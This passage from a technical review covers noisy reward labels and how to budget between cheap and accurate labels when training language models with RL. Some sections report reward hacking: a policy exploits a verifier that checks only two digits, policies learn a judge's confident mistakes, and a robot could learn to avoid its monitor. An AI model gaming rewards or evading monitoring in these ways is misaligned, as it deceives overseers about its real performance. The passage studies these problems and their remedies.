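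On every pass through the data, the algorithm records the policy's most common answer to each problem and the share of rollouts with that answer. After about five passes, it replaces the given label with that answer if the share has been rising and the same answer has been the most common over the whole record. Otherwise it keeps the given label.

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with half the labels wrong. They compared label refinement with three older methods for noisy labels: a penalty on overconfidence; label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain; and small-loss selection, which trains only on the examples that the model fits best. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%.

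| Method | Wrong labels that the model produces | Wrong labels that it never produces |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| GRPO with label smoothing | 35.1% | 37.9% |
| GRPO with small-loss selection | 18.1% | 36.6% |
| GRPO with a confidence penalty | 36.6% | 38.1% |
| GRPO with label refinement | 41.9% | 44.9% |

Small-loss selection works in supervised learning because models tend to fit correct labels first. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the rollouts got the same reward, so the method selects problems that provide no training signal. Ignoring the labels and rewarding the most common answer from the start gave 36.9%, so the given labels were useful even though half of them were wrong.

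Over 90% of the labels that the refinement method chose were right. Across error rates from 10% to 90%, its average gain was 3.6 points when the wrong labels were ones the model never produces and 3.9 points when they were ones it does produce. But when 90% of the labels were wrong and were ones the model produces, the method reached only 25.1%, about the same as no training.

The theory behind the method assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. Zhu and Kang's labels often violate this assumption because they came from the model's most common mistakes. When the most common answer is the wrong label, replacing the label with that answer changes nothing. The refinement study drew its wrong labels from the policy's answers during training, so it did not test the same fixed mistakes.

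In 2024, Wang and colleagues applied a related idea to human preferences. They used the difference between reward models' scores for two replies to estimate how reliable the annotator's choice was, and adjusted reward-model training so that doubtful pairs did less damage. This can catch careless choices, but if annotators consistently prefer longer replies, the reward models learn the same preference and the biased labels look reliable.

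In their screenshot study, Xu, Yang and colleagues tried to keep the policy from settling on wrong labels too early by encouraging varied answers at first and confident ones later in training. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested this kind of regularisation only on randomly corrupted labels, and that the results depend on the model.

Relying on a policy's own answers can also go wrong over longer training. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the majority answer supplied all the rewards. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Label refinement limits this risk by keeping most of the original labels, but a mistake the policy makes consistently will pass both of the method's tests. Finding that mistake requires information from another source, such as a person, a stronger model or an additional test.

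## Is it better to buy many cheap labels or a few accurate ones?

If reward errors are random and rollouts are free, the choice depends only on how fast the error falls as the price of a label rises. But rollouts cost money, and the more they cost, the more it makes sense to buy an accurate label for each one. If the cheap labels are biased, a large enough budget should go to accurate ones.

### If only the labels cost money

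Timor and colleagues start from their result that random label error adds variance to the policy gradient in inverse proportion to the number of rollouts. Let $c$ be the price of labelling one rollout and $\sigma_\eta^2(c)$ the error variance at that price. A budget $B$ pays for $K = B/c$ rollouts, so the added variance is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_\eta^2(c)\, H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2} = c\,\sigma_\eta^2(c) \cdot \frac{H W^2}{B(1-\gamma)^2}$$

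The last fraction does not depend on the price, so the best price is the one that minimises $\Phi(c) = c\,\sigma_\eta^2(c)$. Doubling the price is worthwhile only if it cuts the error variance by more than half. This rule is exact when each answer gets a single label, because the upper limit then equals the real variance. On tasks with many steps, the rule minimises an upper limit that may be far above the real variance.

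Timor and colleagues work through three ways in which error might depend on price.

**Error falls as a power of the price.** If $\sigma_\eta^2(c) = A c^{-p}$, then $\Phi(c) = A c^{1-p}$. The best purchase is the most accurate label on offer when $p$ is above 1 and the cheapest when $p$ is below 1. A specialist who charges twice as much as a crowdworker and has a quarter of the error variance corresponds to $p = 2$ and is worth hiring. When $p = 1$, the price makes no difference. Averaging independent labels gives $p = 1$, because four labels cost four times as much as one and leave a quarter of the variance.

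**Labels become perfect at a finite price.** Suppose $\sigma_\eta^2(c) = \sigma_0^2(1 - c/c_{\max})$. Then $\Phi$ is largest at $c_{\max}/2$ and falls to zero as the price approaches either zero or $c_{\max}$, so mid-priced labels are the worst choice. With $\sigma_0^2 = 1$ and perfect labels at \$10, $\Phi$ is 0.9 for a \$1 label, 2.5 for a \$5 label and 0.9 for a \$9 label. Perfect labels add no error, and nearly free ones add very little because the budget covers so many rollouts.

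**Some error remains at any price.** If $\sigma_\eta^2(c) = \sigma_{\text{floor}}^2 + A/c$, then $\Phi(c) = \sigma_{\text{floor}}^2\, c + A$, which rises with the price, so the cheapest labels are best. This might describe questions on which careful experts still disagree, provided the remaining error is random and independent across rollouts, not a bias the experts share.

Consider again the choice between 900 single judgements and 300 majority votes of three for $900, with annotators who are wrong 20% of the time. A label that is wrong with probability $e$ has an error variance of $e(1-e)$, and it also shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers to $1-2e$. Relative to the square of that gap, the variance is

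$$\frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}$$

which is 0.444 for one judgement and 0.149 for a majority of three. Multiplying by the prices of $1 and $3 gives 0.444 and 0.446, so the two plans are almost exactly tied.

### When rollouts cost money too

The rule omits the cost of producing a rollout, $c_0$, and the variance that the gradient estimate has even with perfect labels. Call that variance $V_0$, and measure it in the same units as the label error, by dividing it by the average squared length of the log-probability gradient. The budget now covers $K = B/(c_0 + c)$ rollouts, and the total variance is proportional to

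$$\frac{(c_0 + c)\,\big(V_0 + \sigma_\eta^2(c)\big)}{B}$$

This extends the rule of Timor and colleagues, who considered only the labelling budget and the variance from label error. If the error variance falls as $A/c$, multiplying out the top line gives

$$c_0 V_0 + A + c V_0 + \frac{c_0 A}{c}$$

Only the last two terms depend on $c$. Setting the derivative $V_0 - c_0 A/c^2$ to zero gives the best spend per rollout:

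$$c^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_0 A}{V_0}}$$

Expensive rollouts and noisy labels both justify spending more on each rollout. A large $V_0$ justifies spending less, because better labels cannot remove it.

Suppose a label costs $0.10 and has an error variance of 4, and $V_0$ is 1. Averaging $m$ labels costs $0.10m$ and leaves an error variance of $4/m$, so $A = 0.4$. If a rollout costs $1, it is best to spend $0.63 on labels for each rollout, which buys about six. If a rollout costs $0.01, the formula gives $0.06, which is less than the price of one label, so one label is best. The table shows the total cost of reducing the variance of the gradient estimate to 0.01.

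| Labels per rollout | Rollouts at $1 | Rollouts at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $550 | $55 |
| 2 | $360 | $63 |
| 3 | $303 | $72 |
| 6 | $267 | $102 |
| 12 | $293 | $161 |

When rollouts are expensive, buying six labels per rollout costs less than half as much in total as buying one. Any number from four to ten keeps the total cost within 5% of the minimum, so a developer needs only rough estimates of $A$ and $V_0$. In this example, a second label lowers the total cost once a rollout costs more than $0.05.

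The same calculation breaks the tie in the $900 example. If half the answers are right and the baseline is one half, $V_0$ is about 0.25. (This ignores the squared length of the true gradient, which is usually small compared with the noise in a large model.) When rollouts are free, the majority vote costs 72% more than single judgements for the same precision. The vote is the better purchase only when a rollout costs more than $1.69. A short chatbot answer costs far less than that, but a coding agent that works for hours on one task could cost more.

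The other two price curves also lead to different advice once rollouts cost money. An error floor acts like extra sampling variance, so the best spend becomes $\sqrt{c_0 A/(V_0 + \sigma_{\text{floor}}^2)}$, which is no longer zero. For labels that become perfect at $c_{\max}$, one of the two extremes is still best, and perfect labels beat free ones when

$$\frac{c_{\max}}{c_0} < \frac{\sigma_0^2}{V_0}$$

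If the error variance of free labels is four times $V_0$, a perfect label is worth up to four times the cost of a rollout.

$V_0$ also changes during training. With a good baseline it is roughly $p(1-p)$ for a pass rate of $p$, which falls from 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% to about 0.01 at 99%. The best number of labels per rollout is then five times higher at 99% than at 50%, which is another reason to save accurate labels for the last few points of accuracy.

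Survey statisticians use a formula of the same form. In a two-stage survey, they select clusters such as villages and then interview people in each one. The best number of interviews per cluster is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost per cluster}}{\text{cost per interview}} \times \frac{\text{variance within clusters}}{\text{variance between clusters}}}$$

A rollout is like a village in a survey, and its labels are like the interviews conducted there. *Optimal allocation for equal probability two-stage design* (Molefe, 2022) describes this choice between more clusters and more interviews per cluster at a fixed cost, and cites Cochran's 1977 textbook on two-stage surveys.

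### Repeated labelling in supervised learning

Researchers in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with given answers, have studied repeated labels for much longer. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) summarises the earlier results. Sheng and colleagues (2008) found that the value of repeated labels depends on the cost of an unlabelled example relative to a label, which is the role of $c_0$ above. Ipeirotis and colleagues (2014) found that repetition is useful only if the workers' accuracy is below some threshold. Lin and colleagues added that whether repetition is useful also depends on how complex a pattern the classifier can represent.

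Khetan and colleagues proved a similar threshold for a method that estimates each worker's accuracy even when every example has only one label. They train a classifier on the raw labels and count how often each worker disagrees with it. A worker who guesses at random disagrees far more often than a careful one. They then weight the labels by the estimated accuracies, retrain the classifier, and repeat. On three sets of images, when unlabelled examples were free and the budget was fixed, the best plan was to label as many images as possible, once each. This matches the square-root rule, which gives the fewest possible labels per example when $c_0$ is zero.

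*ActiveLab* (2023) reached a different conclusion for very noisy labels. It used data from a wall-following robot to simulate two methods, one that labelled only new examples and one that could also collect second opinions on examples already labelled. Second opinions helped even though there were far more unlabelled examples than the budget could cover, and they seemed essential once more than 20% of labels were wrong. The difference may arise because ActiveLab collects second opinions only where they are predicted to be useful, while the square-root rule gives every rollout the same number of labels. It may also matter that a classifier can memorise a wrong label, whereas REINFORCE uses each label once, as a multiplier, so random errors cancel more easily.

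### Three budget regimes

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured how the best mix of cheap and accurate labels changes with the budget. They trained Llama-3 8B, a Meta model from 2024, to answer questions with two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. Accurate labels came from the answer key and cost a notional $1 each. Weak labels came from a model one sixteenth the size and cost $0.10. They trained on the weak labels first, then on the accurate ones. The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three sets of questions. The third column shows results when each question came with two worked examples.

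| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples | Weak share of labels at the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose call the three regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. A small budget buys too few accurate labels to teach the model much, so all the money should go to weak ones. With a medium budget, part of the money buys enough weak labels to bring the model close to the best it can learn from them, and the rest should go to accurate labels. With a large budget, accurate labels alone are enough.

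The last column gives weak labels as a share of all labels, not of spending. Weak labels cost a tenth as much as accurate ones, so a 90% share at $257 is only about half of the spending, and a 30% share at $1,025 is about 4%. The boundaries between regimes are approximate. In a broader average over five sets of questions, accurate labels alone were already best from about $1,024.

Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 accurate labels were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but not reliably enough for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten accurate labels. Mallen and Belrose conclude that it is better to favour quantity with smaller models, although they could not train GPT-4o-mini in quite the same way as the others.

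Random error alone would not produce this pattern, because the square-root rule gives the same advice at every budget. Bias would. The weak labels came from a small model, whose mistakes probably follow a pattern that the larger model can learn. The same thing happens to a policy gradient. Let $c_1$ be the cost of a rollout with a cheap label, $v_1$ the variance of its gradient estimate, and $D$ the squared length of the bias in the gradient. For accurate labels, the cost and variance are $c_2$ and $v_2$, and there is no bias. The average squared errors at budget $B$ are then

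$$\frac{c_1 v_1}{B} + D \quad \text{(cheap)}, \qquad \frac{c_2 v_2}{B} \quad \text{(accurate)}$$

and accurate labels are better once

$$B > \frac{c_2 v_2 - c_1 v_1}{D}$$

For example, let both variances be 1 and $D$ be 0.01. If a rollout costs $0.11 with a cheap label and $1.01 with an accurate one, the threshold is $90. If the bias were half as large, the threshold would be $360. These thresholds are budgets for a single update. The case for accurate labels is stronger over a whole run, because random errors partly cancel across updates while the bias shifts each update in the same direction.

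Mallen and Belrose tested only questions with two possible answers, and they warn that RL may bring further difficulties, such as exploration and rare rewards. No one appears to have repeated their comparison with RL.

### Quantity and quality in reward models

The evidence is more direct for the supervised step of RLHF, which is training the reward model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models in more than 12,000 set-ups, with six base models and two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used an existing reward model to label the comparisons and made it err more often when two responses were similar in quality, as people do. In one test, they used 40,000 comparisons and varied the overall error rate from 5% to 38%. In another, they varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to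 40,000.

Reward models got worse with more label errors and usually improved with more comparisons, but the size of both effects depended on the training method. The usual method, which learns from the difference between two answers' scores, did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. An alternative, which learns to classify each answer separately as a winner or a loser, lost less accuracy as errors increased and improved more consistently with extra labels. A team that can afford only noisy labels may therefore benefit from changing its training method as well as the labels it buys.

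The same study found a way to improve the data without paying more per label. Annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and the answers are often about equally good. Comparing answers to different prompts gave better reward models, mainly because such pairs differ more in quality. But Sun and colleagues did not put a price on accuracy, so their results do not show whether a fixed budget is better spent on more labels or more accurate ones. They also judged each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 answers, which avoided 12,000 RL runs but does not test how a policy behaves when trained against the reward model.

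*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) makes a stronger claim for quality, advising that it matters more than volume when budgeting for labels. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent about nine months on its comparisons, taking between ten seconds and five minutes on each, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs, 1.8% of a pool of 16 million, outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. But the two models differed in more than their labels, and the comparison did not hold spending constant, so it shows that a few hundred thousand good pairs can be enough, but not that they were the best use of the money.

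### Tests in reinforcement learning

The closest test of label accuracy against quantity in RL comes from NVIDIA's *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad et al., 2026). The paper studies noise that remains even when the checker is nearly perfect, because a model can reason badly and guess the right answer, or reason well and slip at the end. To measure this noise, the researchers cut off the last tenth of each rollout's reasoning and had the model rewrite the ending several times. For short, correct rollouts on hard problems, the new endings were right only 74% of the time on average.

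They then used the average score of eight new endings as the reward. Since each ending is short, this roughly doubles the computation for rollouts. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with eight times as many complete rollouts, 128 per prompt instead of 16. In the table, the mathematics results are averages over three years of the AIME competition, and the code results are averages over two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

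| Model and task | Before training | GRPO, 16 rollouts | GRPO, 128 rollouts | 16 rollouts, 8 endings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B, mathematics | 89.3% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, mathematics | 87.8% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 91.4% |
| Nemotron 30B, code | 70.0% | 71.7% | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, code | 67.3% | 72.6% | 73.2% | 74.5% |

More accurate rewards worked better than more rollouts in all four rows, with about a quarter of the computation per training step. They also helped the models peak sooner. If each step with new endings counts as two ordinary steps, the models used between 0.7 and 2 times as much rollout computation to reach their peak as they did with ordinary GRPO.

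Most of the benefit came from the first extra ending. Nemotron's average score on mathematics was 90.8% with ordinary rewards, 92.9% with two endings, 92.8% with four, 93.8% with eight and 93.2% with sixteen. Each ending takes about a tenth as much compute as a rollout, the same ratio as in the example above where six labels were best. The highest score here came with eight endings, which is close to six, but this may be a coincidence because Qian and colleagues did not report the variances that the square-root rule needs.

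Several factors confound this test. When a rollout earned a good reward but had a wrong final answer, the team substituted one of its correct endings, which improves the training text as well as the reward. They chose which checkpoint to report by its score on the test problems, and each AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of one or two points mean little. Rewards based on the new endings also measure something slightly different from the original reward. When the team kept only a quarter of the reasoning or less, training made the model worse, because the reward then mostly reflected how hard the problem was.

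An older result lets us check the variance formula roughly. With error rate $e$ and pass rate $p$, one correctly labelled rollout should be worth

$$1 + \frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2\, p(1-p)}$$

noisy ones. At 30% errors and a pass rate of 50%, that is 6.25. For the larger model that Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained, sixteen rollouts with 30% errors were worth more than one clean one. This fits the prediction but does not test it closely. If 6.25 is about right, correct labels are the better buy whenever a correctly labelled rollout costs less than 6.25 times as much as a noisily labelled one.

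A more expensive reward is not always a better one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two AI judges in otherwise identical GRPO runs on science questions. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, in this case one with 1.7 billion parameters. The probe was trained on 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43. It used 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the larger judge, yet the policy trained with it scored higher (0.643 against 0.594). But GPT-4o also did the final scoring, so part of the advantage may be that the probe had learned to score as GPT-4o does.

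### More prompts or more rollouts per prompt?

A developer who has settled on a kind of label still has to decide how to spread the labels over prompts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse this choice for $n$ prompts with $K$ rollouts each. In their limit on the sampling error, the part that matters here is proportional to

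$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

If every rollout costs the same and the total $nK$ is fixed, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when $n$ is as large as possible. The best plan is then to use as many prompts as the budget allows, with one rollout on each.

Processing a new prompt has a cost that need not be repeated for later rollouts on the same prompt. Let $c_p$ be that cost and $c_r$ the cost of each rollout. Then $n = B/(c_p + K c_r)$, and minimising the limit gives $K^* = (c_p/c_r)^{2/3}$, or 1 if that is larger. If a prompt costs eight times as much as a rollout, four rollouts per prompt are best. Reasoning models usually write far more text than they read, which makes $c_p/c_r$ less than 1 and again favours one rollout.

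That rule treats prompts and rollouts as equally variable. A refinement by Tang and colleagues uses the actual variances and has the same square-root form as the rule for labels:

$$K^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r} \cdot \frac{\text{variance between rollouts on a prompt}}{\text{variance between prompts}}}$$

The cost of a prompt can include human work as well as computation. If engineers spend $55 checking a coding task's tests, each rollout costs $1 and the two variances are equal, the best number of rollouts per task, $K^*$, is about seven. Random label error increases the variance between rollouts, which raises $K^*$. At a pass rate of 50%, labels that are wrong 20% of the time multiply $K^*$ by about 1.7. Misprints in an answer key instead make it better to use more prompts.

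The theory describes how accurately a sample measures a policy's average reward, not how fast a policy learns. It also can't be applied to GRPO without changes, because GRPO needs at least two rollouts per prompt to compute an advantage.

Experiments suggest that using fewer rollouts per prompt makes training more efficient. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 and 64 rollouts per prompt on grade-school mathematics. The model learned more from each prompt with 64, but it reached similar peak accuracy with 5, using a fraction of the computation. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), going from one rollout per prompt to four cut the number of training rounds for a Llama model from about 200 to 100. The model therefore needed twice as many rollouts in total, and its test accuracy did not improve. Mitsuhashi and colleagues did find higher accuracy with more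 rollouts per prompt, but all their runs covered the same prompts, so the runs with more rollouts also used more computation.

### Environment data or reward labels?

Some developers train a policy, such as one that controls a robot, inside a learned simulation instead of the real world. They then need both transitions, which show what happens after each action, and reward labels. Timor and colleagues ask how to divide a budget between the two.

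They assume that each model's error falls as a power of the amount of data, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} = A_d N_{\text{dyn}}^{-\alpha}$ for the simulation and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} = A_r N_{\text{rew}}^{-\beta}$ for the rewards. They also prove that the resulting error in the policy's estimated total reward is at most a weighted sum of the two. At the best split, the last dollar spent on either kind of data reduces this sum equally. If $S_{\text{dyn}}$ and $S_{\text{rew}}$ are the amounts spent on transitions and on reward labels, that condition gives

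$$\frac{S_{\text{dyn}}}{S_{\text{rew}}} = M\,\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{\beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}$$

where $M$ measures how strongly simulation errors build up over a rollout compared with reward errors. In other words, spending on each kind of data should be proportional to its share of the total error multiplied by its exponent. $M$ is smaller when later rewards count for less, so tasks with short horizons need relatively more reward labels.

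In a synthetic test, ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89% but the simulation error by only 22%, corresponding to exponents of 0.96 and 0.11. With these exponents, the condition for the best split implies that $N_{\text{rew}}$ should grow roughly as $N_{\text{dyn}}^{0.57}$. A project that collects 100 times as many transitions would then need only about 14 times as many reward labels.

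The exact ratio is much harder to calculate, because $M$ depends on worst-case limits on how sharply the simulation, rewards and policy can change. In 30 control problems, the formula overestimated the best ratio every time, typically by a factor of nearly 2,000. When Timor and colleagues instead measured how much model errors changed the policy's total reward in other test problems, the predicted ratio was typically within about 5% of the best one in nonlinear cases. They note that such measurements may be impractical for large systems. The growth rate of 0.57 does not depend on $M$, so this problem doesn't affect it, but it comes from one small artificial environment and could be quite different elsewhere.

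## Which outputs are worth an expensive label?

A developer can use a cheap judge to score most rollouts, which leaves money for accurate labels on the rest. It is hard to choose which rollouts should get the accurate labels before anyone has labelled them.

### Paying to see a reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, turned this choice into a formal problem. At each step, an agent picks an action and decides whether to pay a fee $c$ to see the reward. It earns the reward either way. In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown average payoffs. Its regret over $n$ rounds is

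$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\big)\right]$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best option, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

A label has value only if it improves a later decision, because buying it doesn't change the reward the agent receives. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.50, and option B gives either 0.30 or 0.60 with equal probability. Without a label, the agent should choose A, because B averages 0.45. Trying B once to get a label lowers expected reward by 0.05, in addition to the fee. Half the time, the label shows that B is better and the agent gains 0.10 in every later round, so the label is worth an average of 0.05 per later round. At a fee of 2, it is worth buying only if more than 41 rounds remain after the trial. If B gave either 0.10 or 0.40, the agent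 would be just as uncertain about it, but the label would be worthless because A would be better either way.

Noisy labels make the problem much harder. One noisy label rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values labels one at a time will stop buying too early. It has to consider long series of labels. For rewards of 0 or 1, the problem can be solved exactly, but the number of situations to consider grows as $n^{2K}$ for $K$ options and $n$ rounds. With six options and 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of $10^{48}$ situations.

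The fee also raises the unavoidable losses. In the ordinary problem, comparing two nearly equal options loses little reward, but here each comparison incurs the full fee. Krueger and colleagues note that worst-case regret therefore grows as $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$, a tenfold difference over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

The best plan is to buy labels at the start and then stop for good. An agent that declines a label learns nothing and has one fewer round in which to use the next one, so the next label can only be worth less. This argument assumes that the options stay the same, but a language model keeps producing new kinds of output as it trains, so a developer who stopped buying labels for good would be taking a risk.

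In tasks with several steps, some rewards are never worth labeling. Every game of chess starts from the same position, for example, so a reward for reaching it cannot affect any decision. One test environment has a long corridor that ends in a fork, and only the two final states are worth labeling. Algorithms that estimated the value of each label separately did well there. In another environment, these algorithms bought too many labels and did worse overall.

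### When paying is not enough

Sometimes an agent cannot observe its reward just by requesting a label. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot whose owner gives feedback only when at home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no feedback, but the spill is still bad. The robot should not conclude that unobserved actions don't matter, or that avoiding the owner is a good way to avoid criticism.

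Their framework adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and penalties, and determines whether the agent sees each reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives a small example in which the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but incurs a penalty. The best policy never presses the button, but the agent has to press it to find out what that policy is. Exploration methods that only try actions that might be optimal can therefore fail to find the best policy.

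Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* where one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure that the agent can never observe. Their algorithm first tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes the worst about the others, so it takes the gold. They also proved the first limit on how much experience such an agent needs. Their theory assumes that the monitor either shows the true reward or shows nothing, which an AI judge can't guarantee.

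These studies used environments small enough for an algorithm to keep a separate record for every state. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) extended the framework to agents that generalise from monitored states to unmonitored ones, as a reward model does.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and information

With language models, developers mostly use simpler rules. The most common is to buy labels where the reward model's prediction is uncertain. If the model gives a probability $p$ that people will prefer the first of two answers, a standard measure of uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%.

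*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with a slower, stronger AI judge. The reward model compares pairs of answers and passes the pairs it is uncertain about to the judge. On reward-model benchmarks, this clearly beat sending random pairs to the judge at the same cost. It also improved the policies trained with RLHF.

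A prediction near 50% can mean that the reward model has not learned enough, or that people are evenly split. Another label helps in the first case but not much in the second. Training several reward models can separate the two, because models that lack information tend to disagree with one another. The expected information from a label, in bits, is

$$H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and the second term averages the entropies of the individual predictions. If every model predicts 50%, both terms are 1 and the label should reveal nothing about which model is right. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the second term is only 0.47, so the label should provide 0.53 bits.

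None of these measures reflects whether a label would change the policy. A developer can be very unsure about an output, as with option B, and still have no use for its label.

In RLVR, a developer may also have to choose which problems to get answer keys for. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) selects problems using the model's internal activations during one attempt at each. Each answer obtained can then be used to score every later rollout on that problem. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) selects individual outputs instead. Its method can admit an output to training, send it to a second verifier within a fixed budget, or leave it out. It then uses separate calibration data to limit the risk from the admitted outputs.

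### A comparison of sampling strategies

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared ways of choosing pairs for people to judge. The study simulated noisy comparisons among 100 items with known values, then measured how well each method's estimates correlated with those values. The usual approach picks pairs at random and fits the logistic preference model used in RLHF. The best alternative, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament and pairs the items that look most evenly matched.

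Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, about 86% fewer than random pairs, which needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. Comparing every item with every other took 4,950 comparisons per round and needed more than 15,000 in total to clearly outperform Swiss InfoGain. A mixed plan that started with random pairs and then ran a tournament did worse than the usual approach when few comparisons were allowed.

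The saving would probably be smaller in practice. The simulation used no language model or real annotators. With only 4,950 possible pairs, 17,500 random comparisons repeat each pair about three and a half times on average, while a real reward model has to generalise to answers that nobody has compared. The published code for the usual method also stops after 20 small fitting steps, which may have hurt its results. Swiss InfoGain ranks pairs by $p(1-p)$, which measures uncertainty rather than information gain, so it would keep choosing pairs on which people are evenly split.

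### Sending people the AI's probable mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used people to correct an AI labeller. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of replies, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores both replies in each pair. A large margin for the reply that GPT-4o chose suggests that the label is right. A small or negative margin suggests a mistake.
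3. Where the reward model contradicts GPT-4o most strongly, the algorithm reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the AI labels with larger margins. The process then repeats.

The team worked on a quarter of each data set and used the final reward model to label the rest. On Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies, human labels on 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

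They then trained small Qwen models directly on the preference pairs. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose each model's answers over those from the same model before preference training.

| Source of the labels | Helpful and harmless replies | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
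| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On both tasks, labels for selected outputs beat the same number of labels for randomly chosen outputs. They even beat a full set of human labels by about two points.

However, the experiment collected no new human labels. The team trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed the 20 to 25% of labels the model disagreed with, and treated the result as correct. The "human" labels were therefore cleaner than real ones and unusually easy for a reward model to learn. The 6 to 7% also excludes the full set of human labels used to create this standard. Real annotators would probably make more mistakes on the selected pairs than on typical ones, because the method selects hard cases.

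Besides selecting which outputs humans should label, the method gave human labels extra weight and filtered out doubtful AI labels. In a test that started from a weaker AI labeller, five rounds of buying human labels raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the extra weight and the filter, five rounds reached only 75.8%.

### Confident mistakes

Checking only the rollouts a judge is unsure about misses its confident mistakes. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 rollouts and is wrong on 40% of the 200 it is unsure about and 10% of the 800 it is confident about. Each group contains 80 mistakes. An expert who checks the 200 uncertain rollouts will fix 80 mistakes, while one who checks 200 at random will fix only about 32. But about 16 of those 32 will be confident mistakes, which the first expert would never see. If the confident mistakes are systematic, the policy can learn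 to exploit them, and disagreement between reward models will not reveal them if all the models learned from that judge.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a stronger result for verifiers that accept every right answer and some wrong ones. The training record would look the same if all the accepted answers were right, so no analysis of the prompts, outputs, labels or gradients is guaranteed to detect the errors, or to reduce them without also reducing right answers. The theorem allows for every pattern of errors that fits the verifier's labels. A developer who knows the task may have good reason to suspect certain outputs, but that knowledge has to come from outside the verifier.

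Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers by buying labels that show whether those answers are really right. The training update then lowers the probability of the wrong answers that the audits found. Before applying this correction, the algorithm removes any part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the audits represent the errors well, probability moves from wrong accepted answers to right ones.

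The experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. The share of right answers was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them.

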